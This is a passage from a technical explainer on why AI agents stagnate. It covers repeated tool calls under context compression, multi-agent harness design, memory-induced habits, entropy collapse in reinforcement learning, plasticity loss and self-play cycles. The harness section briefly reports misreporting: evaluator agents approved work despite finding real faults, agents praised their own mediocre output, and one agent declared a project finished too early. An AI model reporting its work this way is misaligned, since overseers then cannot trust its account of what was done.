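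Nobody should feed false results to a working agent, because it might pay a bill twice if told that the first payment had failed. The experiment is more useful for diagnosis, since an agent that does better with worse information was probably stuck in a routine rather than reasoning from what it saw. Each noise level had only 30 trials. A simple trial-and-error strategy modeled on human behavior solved the physical version of the puzzle every time.

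### Why context compression brings loops back

Harness designers control compression of the agent's history more directly than any other cause of looping. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks with its full history. The rate rose to 51% when the harness summarized anything beyond 8,192 tokens, 57% with a 4,096-token limit and 65% with a 2,048-token limit. Larger commercial models also looped more with summaries. On tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33% of runs with its full history and 62% with summaries.

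In the test described earlier, the agent repeated a call far more often once the record of it was gone, which suggests that lost records are a cause of loops. In follow-up tests at moments when the agent had looped, a one-line statement of the action and its result worked almost as well as the original text (18% repeats compared with 15%). A note that the agent had proposed the action, without running it, made no difference. A summary can therefore be brief, but it has to state that the agent took the action and what the result was.

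Better summaries solved only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues tried summaries with a list of every executed call, warnings about earlier actions, and a searchable memory, but the agent still looped in 43% to 63% of tasks. The policy causes the remaining loops, as described earlier.

### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, corrects the policy with examples from the agent's own runs. When the agent repeats a call and gets the same answer, the software looks ahead in that run for the first different action that is not itself a repeat. It then pairs the repeated action, as the one to avoid, with the later action, as the one to prefer. In the server-counting run, the pair would be the second search and the eventual marking of the server. If the agent never escapes the loop, the software discards the example.

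The method needs no person to label the actions and no information about whether the task succeeded. In fact, 83% of the pairs came from runs that failed. Chen and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the history just before the repeat, y⁻ is the repeated action and y⁺ is the later one. The policy being trained is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.05, scales the difference. The loss falls as π comes to favor the later action over the repeated one more than π₀ does.

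At the start, the two policies are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. During training, the log-probability of the repeated actions fell by 92.0 on average, and that of the preferred actions fell by 7.1. For a pair with these changes, the bracket is −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 4.2, and the loss is about 0.01. The agent thus learned mainly to avoid the repeated actions, since even the preferred actions became less likely. The choice of preferred action also mattered, because when Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random earlier action, the agent looped in 42% of tasks instead of 6%.

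The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. DeLoop-Mix adds 4,635 pairs from other environments to DeLoop's 8,000.

| Method | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no compression | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| Compressed history, no remedy | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Searchable memory | 42.7% | 27.7% | 13.3 | 26.1 |
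| ACON compressor | 46.3% | 29.3% | 14.8 | 20.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 compressor | 46.7% | 23.7% | 14.5 | 26.8 |
| Older history cut off | 65.3% | 18.0% | 16.1 | 34.8 |
| Duplicate blocker (counting refused calls) | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24.9 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Token repetition penalty | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24.1 |
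| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23.2 |
| Run ended when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21.6 |
| Imitating solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 | 25.2 |
| Imitating full-history runs | 43.7% | 26.3% | 11.5 | 26.6 |
| Preference pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Loop pairs selected by task success | 22.3% | 25.7% | 8.1 | 11.3 |
| Reward for matching the correct action | 52.7% | 25.0% | 14.2 | 21.0 |
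| Penalty for each repeat during training | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| DeLoop-Mix | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 | 9.6 |

DeLoop nearly eliminated loops and halved token use, but the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Most results come from one run each, so differences of a few points in tasks solved could be due to chance.

### Fewer loops did not always mean more tasks solved

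Runs with a loop fail more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of them failed, compared with 12% of the others. That comparison exaggerates the damage loops do, because hard tasks produce both loops and failures. In three further environments where Chen and colleagues tested DeLoop-Mix, success hardly moved or fell:

| Environment | Loop rate before and after | Tasks solved before and after |
|---|---|---|
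| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

Conversely, training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments left its CodeGym loop rate at 55.3%, but the model solved 31.3% of the tasks, more than it did with DeLoop. DeLoop did help larger models, raising the share of tasks solved from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. These gains recovered most of the performance the models had lost to compression.

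An agent can always avoid loops by taking fewer actions. Chen and colleagues quantify this for an agent that cannot tell repeats from new actions. If each action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, and the agent may make at most ε repeats per task on average, then it can take at most ε/δ actions per task on average. With δ at 0.25, an agent allowed one repeat in ten tasks can average at most 0.4 actions per task. When they trained with a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks.

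DeLoop made the agent finish sooner. At points where the original agent had looped, the trained agent submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 4%. Finishing early did not seem to reduce success on the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of these tasks, but the trained agent took 2.7 steps and the original took 13.0. The trained agent also looped less than the original in runs of similar length, so shorter runs explain only part of the improvement.

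This training could still harm a long-running agent. When repeating a call had previously returned a different answer, so that another try made sense, the trained agent tried again 36% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. An agent that watches an inbox needs those retries. The tests also stopped after 30 rounds and compressed the history at a few thousand tokens, so they are weak evidence about week-long runs with much larger contexts. Completed tasks and useful retries are worth tracking alongside the loop rate. The duplicate blocker is easy to add to the trained agent, and in one run the combination executed a repeated call in 1.3% of tasks and solved 27.7%.

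### Fresh starts and written handoffs

Changing the structure of the run can help where retraining is impossible, as it is for most users of commercial models. One approach is to clear the context and start a new agent that reads a written handoff from the last one. Anthropic distinguishes this from compressing the context, after which the same agent continues. Its engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. Starting a new agent fixed this where compression had not, but it used more tokens and added delay and complexity.

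Restarting an agent with a fresh context removes the repeated text that would make another repeat more likely. It also removes the record of what the agent has already tried, so whether the new agent does better depends on the handoff notes. A useful entry might read: "Raised the timeout to 60 seconds; test 14 still failed at the same line. Next: log the server's reply." If the entry is only "working on test 14", the next agent may raise the timeout again. The notes must also include the agent's safety instructions, because compressing the context can drop them.

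AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference, describes an Anthropic design in which the first agent turns a request into files for later agents, including a feature list, a progress file, a version history of the code and a setup script. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. A new agent can then pick an unfinished feature without reconstructing what happened before.

Agents' notes can go stale too. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had agents frequently rewrite their scratchpad instead of appending to it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* lists this among several measures against drift, along with summarizing automatically and encouraging agents to question assumptions and change course.

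### Separate planners, workers and judges

A duplicate blocker would not catch the kind of stagnation seen in Cursor's first experiments with many agents on one project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that chose their own tasks through a shared file. They held the file's lock for too long, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Even with better locking, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress. Pipis and colleagues found that their networks similarly preferred an easy action to a hard, useful one, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

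Lin addressed this by separating the agents' roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each finished one task without regard to the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The next cycle started fresh. Agents arranged this way worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin reports that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

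Cursor later merged planning and supervision into one agent and dropped the judge. Lin reports that this agent slept at random, stopped giving out work and declared the project finished too early. He attributes this to the agent having too many duties at once. In the final version, planners could create subplanners for parts of the project, and every worker sent back a handoff with its results, concerns and any departures from the plan. Prompts that asked for 20 to 100 tasks led to more ambitious plans than prompts that asked for many tasks.

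Anthropic separated the roles for another reason. Agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Its harness had a planner, a generator that wrote the software, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and graded it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on tests for what would count as done. The evaluator took several rounds of tuning because early versions found real faults in the work but then justified approving it anyway. In design tasks, after every evaluation, the generator also had to decide whether to refine its current idea or abandon it. On the tenth attempt at a museum website, it scrapped a polished but predictable page and built a three-dimensional gallery.

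Anthropic gave the full harness and a single agent the same single request, to build a program for making video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls, while the harness's games were playable. But the harness cost over 20 times as much, and its planner also wrote a much more ambitious specification, so the comparison cannot show how much the evaluator contributed.

Both companies describe their own products, and neither ran controlled comparisons with repeated runs, equal budgets and one change at a time. Lines of code and commits also measure activity better than progress. Cursor's first simple browser had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial instructions.

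Some of this structure becomes unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, it also dropped the division into stages. Its first attempt to simplify the harness removed too much at once, and the engineers could no longer tell which parts mattered. They then removed one part at a time and checked the result, a sensible routine for operators after each change of model.

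## Keeping a learning agent able to explore and change

An agent that never repeats a call can still stagnate because of what it has learned. Its memory can keep it following a habit, reinforcement learning can remove variety from its policy, and long training can leave its network less able to learn. All three can show up as a flat line on a progress chart, but they need different fixes.

### A memory that fixes a habit

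In *APEX*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two agents in a maze of 25 rooms. Both used the model Gemini 3 Flash, had 20 attempts of ten steps each, and saw only the current room and its exits. One agent used Reflexion, a method in which it wrote a note after each attempt on what had worked and what to change, then read its notes before the next attempt. The other agent remembered nothing. The agent with notes settled on a route to a room worth 40 points and never found the room worth 80. The memoryless agent scored less on average but sometimes reached the 80-point room.

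In two of the three text adventure games, the agent with notes likewise had a higher average score but a lower best score. Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse. The notes describe what the agent did, so they help it improve a known route but don't mention routes it never tried. The average score hides the problem because it rises as the agent settles on a known route.

An operator can test for this by running a copy of the agent without its memory on the same tasks and comparing both their best and average results. The memoryless copy's results will vary more, so its best result may be luck. The operator can check this by repeating the method that produced it.

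APEX replaces the notes with a map of milestones, such as "collect the brass lantern". The map records which milestones must be reached before others, how often the agent has tried each one, and the average and variance of its reward. To choose its next milestone, the agent draws a random number for each available one from a bell curve centered on its average reward, and pursues the one with the highest number. The curve's standard deviation is √(variance/number of tries), so it is wider for milestones with few tries or highly variable rewards. If one milestone has averaged 40 points over 20 tries with a variance of 25, and another has averaged 30 over four tries with a variance of 400, the agent picks the second about 16% of the time. The agent always pursues available milestones it has never tried before returning to the others.

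Every five attempts, a language model corrects the map and passes credit back from later milestones to the ones that made them possible. With the discount of 0.6 that Li and colleagues used, a key that earns no points itself but opens a room worth 10 points gets a credit of 6. The model then looks through summaries of recent attempts for things the agent saw but never tried, and adds up to six of them as new milestones. In the game Pentari, the average score rose from 28 to 43 after the model added opening a chest as a milestone.

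APEX had the best final score in all nine games tested. Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of it in three games:

| Version | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 59.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| APEX | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| APEX without the search for untried options | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| APEX with a plain list instead of a map | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| APEX with a random milestone 10% of the time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |

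Occasional random choices did worse than choices based on uncertainty. But each score averages the last five attempts in a game, apparently from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. In another test of Zork1, APEX scored 70.2 at its default setting and 73.0 when it updated the map more often.

The advantage was smaller on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites. APEX scored 55.9% there, compared with 50.5% for an agent that kept transcripts of its past attempts and 44.3% for Reflexion. The model calls for the whole test cost $318 with APEX and $306 with Reflexion, so the extra exploration added little to the cost.

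The method needs tasks that break down into milestones, and it cannot propose an option that the agent has seen no sign of. The games also restarted after every attempt, whereas a live deployment does not. Restarting makes mistakes harmless and lets the agent choose differently at the first fork. An agent that works continuously may stay in one part of its world and collect experience only there, and a bad experiment might delete a customer's files. The agent could first try new milestones in a test copy of its environment.

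### Why reinforcement learning removes variety

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that it earns higher scores on the tasks it attempts. The usual rule, the policy gradient, makes actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and actions in worse-than-average attempts less likely. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the average.

This rule can remove a method that works perfectly well. Suppose an agent uses method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A and B always succeed and earn 1 point, while C always fails and earns 0. The average is 0.9, so A and B have an advantage of 0.1 and C has −0.9. In a simple policy that stores a separate score for every action, each update changes that score by

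learning rate × probability × advantage.

A's score rises twice as fast as B's because the agent uses A twice as often. After one large update with a learning rate of 10, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%. The agent now uses B less, although B works as well as A.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule for such a policy:

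change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance over the policy's actions. Entropy falls when the likely actions also have high advantages, but it can rise when a rare action has a high advantage.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last two-thirds of training added less than 7% of the gain. Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

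R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. Performance can rise no higher than b − a, which it reaches when entropy falls to zero. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.6, for example, accuracy is 44% at an entropy of 0.5 and 50% at zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy about 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

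A close fit does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau, since a model also becomes more certain as it learns. Cui and colleagues say the pattern may not be universal, because studies with other models or training data found different ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check for lost variety, but it does not prove that variety has been lost. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

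### Repetitive reasoning in trained agents

Agents that act over several turns can also lose variety in their reasoning. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on simple games and an online shopping task. In a game where the models chose between two uncertain payoffs, they at first reasoned about the options in many ways but later repeated the same phrases. The researchers called this the Echo Trap.

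A drop in the spread of rewards was sometimes an early warning of collapse. In one run on the frozen lake game, the spread fell sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, however, both fell around step 10. Spikes in gradient size came late, and the models rarely recovered after them.

A follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), *RAGEN-2*, describes a failure that ordinary entropy measures miss. Suppose an agent has 20 stock plans and picks one at random for every puzzle. Its plans for any single puzzle vary a lot, but they have nothing to do with the puzzle. The following identity separates the two kinds of variety:

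H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies when the input X stays the same, and the mutual information I(X; Z) is how much the reasoning depends on the input. For the agent with stock plans, I(X; Z) is zero even though H(Z | X) is high.

To test for this, the software takes a piece of reasoning and calculates how likely the model would be to write it for each input in a batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the input that actually produced it should usually give the highest probability. With 64 inputs, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, one measure of this kind correlated with task success at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated with it at between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, so the test should supplement the task score rather than replace it.

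The proposed cause is a lack of useful reward differences. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the weights. Other parts of the training objective, such as a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the original model, still change the weights, and they act the same way regardless of the input. The remedy is to update the model only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts. In one comparison, this raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 23.6%. It also shortened training steps by 26% to 41%.

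The filter can also discard useful data. It lowered success by 5 points in a frozen lake run where all the tasks had similar reward variance. Its advantage disappeared when at least 80% of the game's outcomes were random, because the rewards then varied mostly by luck.

### What it costs to keep variety

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for spreading probability over more options. Cui and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus. The two smallest had little effect, the largest made entropy explode, and the other kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilized entropy but made performance worse. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that performance with a fixed bonus plateaued at about the same step as without one, while performance with an adaptive bonus kept improving. The adaptive bonus also made answers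 somewhat longer.

PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, limits each update by clipping, which stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A rewarded token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to only about 1.2%, while one at 50% can reach 60%. Raising the upper limit gives rare tokens more room to become likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this explanation, since it finds that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

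Cui and colleagues compared a higher upper limit with two methods that restrain only the tokens contributing most to the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov leaves a few of these tokens out of the update, about 2 in 10,000. KL-Cov penalizes large changes to them. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, with GRPO, a relative of PPO, as the baseline:

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
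|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's once the baseline leveled off. Because it also improved accuracy, this result is better evidence than the fitted curve that losing entropy was holding the models back. However, both methods require tuning new settings, and nobody knows the best level of entropy for a given task. The higher upper limit helped early on, but training later became unstable. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) also finds that the higher limit prevents collapse but not a later stall, and warns that with too much entropy, noise overwhelms the learning signal.

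Varied starting states give the agent different situations to learn from, but with a fixed number of attempts per update, more starting states leave fewer attempts at each. In the first RAGEN study, models trained on Sokoban did best on other tasks with four attempts per state. They solved 21.5% of Frozen Lake games, compared with 18.0% with 32 attempts per state and 12.5% with one or two. The test used 256 games, so the gap between 21.5% and 18.0% could be chance, but the drop to 12.5% is less likely to be. With only one attempt at a state, the model has no other attempt at that state to compare it with. A second model that writes new problems, or a reward for curiosity, can also supply variety, but neither restores a network's ability to learn.

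### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things, as opposed to forgetting old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long series of equally difficult tasks. Each task was to distinguish between two of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, such as cats and houses, or stop signs and school buses. For each task, the researchers trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images, then tested it on 200 others. They kept the network's weights from one task to the next, except those in its final output layer.

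On early tasks, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The networks had lost some of their ability to learn, since the tasks had not become harder.

This can also happen when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO to walk on a floor whose friction never changed. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

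An inactive unit outputs almost nothing for any input, so it receives almost no gradient and its weights stop changing. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how gradients left over from earlier tasks can point in the wrong direction for the current one, and how growing weights can slow learning. For example, in a network whose output does not depend on the overall size of its weights, doubling the weights halves the gradient.

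Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps replacing the least useful units. After each ordinary training update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
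3. When the total exceeds 1, it selects the least useful of these older units.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero.
5. It subtracts 1 from the total.

Setting the new unit's outgoing weights to zero keeps it from disturbing what the network has learned, and the age limit gives it time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the method replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

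Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. A penalty on large weights also worked there, but on the robot, the penalty alone made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation did better on the robot, although it also needed a slight weight penalty. Adam, dropout and normalization, all standard training techniques, made the loss of plasticity worse.

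### Does this affect large language models?

Small language models lose plasticity, and larger ones probably lose it later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

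Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted this formula to the point where it began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline by only 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These predictions go far beyond the model sizes tested, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect they measured as relatively small. But three of the models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so keeping the mixture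 constant does not prevent the decline.

An agent that trains on a few million tokens a day would take centuries to reach a trillion. But pretraining counts toward the total, so a model may already be near its limit when the agent starts work. Reinforcement learning might also degrade a network faster or slower than text prediction does. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) found that inactive units built up quickly during the tuning of two 3-billion-parameter models, and that periodic resets countered this.

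Training a copy of the agent on an unfamiliar task is a more direct test for lost plasticity than counting inactive units, which is not reliable. In the multilingual study, more than 95% of the units in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model became inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model, which lost plasticity severely, showed no such increase after the fifth cycle.

A complete reset can do more harm than good. *FIRE* (2026) reports that fully reset language models did worse than models that had lost plasticity, because the reset erased everything they knew. Partial resets worked better. *AltNet* (2025) also reports that performance drops right after a reset, so an operator should compare the agents only after retraining.

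### Finding the cause

The tests below should run on copies of the agent in a test environment, starting with memory because it is the easiest to check. The second test should use cleared memory, since old notes could hold back even an agent with a varied policy. In the third, a partial reset or an older saved version of the weights is safer than a full reset. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used resets in a similar way and found that they greatly helped large dense networks that had stopped improving, but did not help sparse networks that had kept their plasticity.

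If an agent's weights never change, it cannot lose plasticity while it works, but training before its release may already have narrowed its policy.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory and keep the weights | The agent finds better methods | Its memory has fixed a habit | Record untried options and choose among them by uncertainty |
| Sample many attempts at a moderately higher temperature | Some attempts succeed in new ways | Its policy has lost variety | Train on tasks with varied rewards and restrain the updates that cut entropy most |
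| Partly reset the weights, then train this copy and an unchanged copy equally on a new task | Only the reset copy learns well | Its network has lost plasticity | Replace little-used units and limit the growth of weights |
| All three | No improvement | The tasks, the tools or the model's basic ability may be the limit | Change the tasks or tools, or use a stronger model |

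## Stopping cycles when agents learn from each other

An agent whose tasks never change will eventually run out of things to learn from them. One remedy is to have agents compete, so that they set each other's tasks. In coevolution, two or more populations evolve together, and each one's success depends on the others. In self-play, an agent trains against current or older copies of itself. In both, opponents make up much of a learner's environment, which gets harder as they improve. But an agent can beat every current opponent and still be no better than it was a month ago.

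### How winning every week leads back to the start

The rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier trains each week against last week's version of itself. This table adds its record against all its earlier versions:

| Week | Move | Against last week's version | Against all earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Win | 1 win |
| 3 | Scissors | Win | 1 win, 1 loss |
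| 4 | Rock | Win | 1 win, 1 draw, 1 loss |
| 5 | Paper | Win | 2 wins, 1 draw, 1 loss |
| 6 | Scissors | Win | 2 wins, 1 draw, 2 losses |
| 7 | Rock | Win | 2 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |

The third column is all the training process sees, and it shows unbroken success.

Agents that learn from each other may keep cycling even when a better strategy is available. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) had two populations play rock-paper-scissors against each other and evolve the probability of playing each move. Every player could have evolved the best strategy, an even mix of all three moves. But whenever one population leaned slightly toward paper, the other gained by playing more scissors, and the two completed a full cycle about every 40 generations.

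Watson and Pollack invented simpler games for studying these cycles in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. The players are numbers, so it's easy to see how good each one really is. In one game, a player is a pair of numbers, higher is better, and a contest compares only the position where the two players are closest. Suppose the champion is (10, 10). A challenger with (5, 11) wins, because the second numbers are closer and 11 beats 10. Then (6, 5) beats (5, 11), because the first numbers are closer and 6 beats 5. The new champion is worse than the original on both numbers and would lose to it. Bucci and Pollack prove in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles these games.

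The same thing happened to simulated robots in Nolfi and Floreano's *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close, and prey either hid by a wall or kept running. Chasing beats hiding, running beats chasing, waiting beats running, and hiding beats waiting. In the best of ten runs, the prey discovered running in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. Each robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, but the cycle was longer than ten generations.

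### Disengagement and mediocre play

Learning can also stop because one side wins too easily. Miconi and Channon, in *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, call this disengagement. Once every predator loses to every prey, all predators get the same score, so selection cannot favor the better predators and the predator population changes at random. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when all attempts earn the same reward, as described earlier.

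Miconi and Channon's remedy is to compare two members of the losing side against the same opponent, using a continuous score. If one predator gets within 2 centimeters of the prey and another only within 20, the first wins the comparison even though neither caught it. The score must reflect real progress, because otherwise a predator could learn to follow closely without ever learning to catch anything.

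In a third failure, both sides settle for mediocre play. Two game-playing agents might keep repeating an easy draw, for example, because neither gains from trying something else. Ficici and Pollack called this a mediocre stable state in 1998.

An ordinary score chart cannot reliably distinguish these cases. If two sides each win about half their games, they may both be improving, cycling, or stuck. Disengagement is easier to spot because the results are one-sided, but a one-sided result could also mean that one agent has mastered the game.

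### Keeping a hall of fame

Rosin and Belew proposed saving the best agent of every generation in a "hall of fame", an archive of opponents for testing later agents. To evaluate a new agent, the software draws opponents at random from the whole archive and averages the results. A strategy that beats only the latest opponent scores poorly.

Training against all earlier versions slows the rock-paper-scissors cycle but doesn't end it. Suppose the agent chooses the move that does best against all its earlier versions combined, and keeps its current move if there is a tie. After playing rock in week 1, it plays paper for 3 weeks, scissors for 6, rock for 9 and paper for 12. The agent keeps switching because each move loses to another, so only the full archive of its versions approaches an even mix of the three moves.

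When Nolfi and Floreano drew ten opponents from a "hall of fame" of all earlier generations instead of using the latest ten, the robots kept one type of strategy for longer and refined it. Their average performance against opponents from all generations rose steadily. But when the prey had a camera, robots evolved without a hall of fame tended to beat robots evolved with one. The camera let the prey improve a strategy instead of switching, so ordinary coevolution was already making progress.

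The hall of fame can hold back such progress. After 100 generations, a random draw of ten opponents has only a 10% chance of including the latest one. Selection increasingly favors agents suited to the history of one particular run, which Miconi and Channon call ossification.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared four methods on a similar task, with ten runs of each and 75 billion simulation steps per run. All four made progress in the long term, but the hall of fame went through periods of decline. Letting ten populations contribute to a shared archive produced better robots, probably because the opponents were more varied.

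The best method kept 80 predators and 80 prey instead of an archive. It trained copies of ten from each side against ten strong opponents, then tested those copies against all 80 opponents. A trained copy replaced a weaker member only if it did better in this wider test, which included opponents it had not trained against. This was the only method whose robots improved in every phase. In a final tournament, its predators scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.28 for the hall of fame, and its prey scored 0.72, compared with 0.51. These results come from a single predator-and-prey task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but testing on unseen opponents is a sensible check for any method.

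### Training against a mixture or a league

If no single strategy is best, an agent can train against a mixture. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes a procedure called Nash response:

1. Play every pair of agents in the population against each other.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium, which here is a set of probabilities for choosing among the agents that no member can beat on average.
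3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities, add it to the population and repeat.

If the population contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is all paper, so the new agent learns scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each one-third of the time. Nothing beats that mixture, so training stops. The operator then has to deploy the mixture, because the newest agent plays only scissors and still loses to rock.

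The paper also proves that any two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part works like a chess rating, where the higher-rated player has the advantage. The cyclic part averages out across opponents, so an overall rating cannot show it. Rock, paper and scissors, for example, all have the same rating. A variant of the procedure, the rectified Nash response, trains agents against the opponents they already beat or tie, which encourages them to develop different strengths.

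Google DeepMind used a league of agents to train AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Main agents played against current and saved versions of themselves, playing more often against those that were hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league. Saved copies of all these agents joined the pool of opponents. If a main agent forgot how to defend an old weakness, an exploiter could find that weakness again and beat it.

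| Remedy | Main cost | Cycles it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | Storage, and less and less practice against new opponents | Slow cycles, and cycles through strategies missing from the archive |
| Nash mixture | A match for every pair (4,950 for 100 agents) | Cycles through strategies outside the population, or if only the newest agent goes into use |
| League | Training many agents at once | Cycles through weaknesses that no exploiter finds |
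| Testing on unseen opponents | A large population and extra matches | Cycles through strategies that nobody in the population uses |

### Digital Red Queen: programs that fight their ancestors
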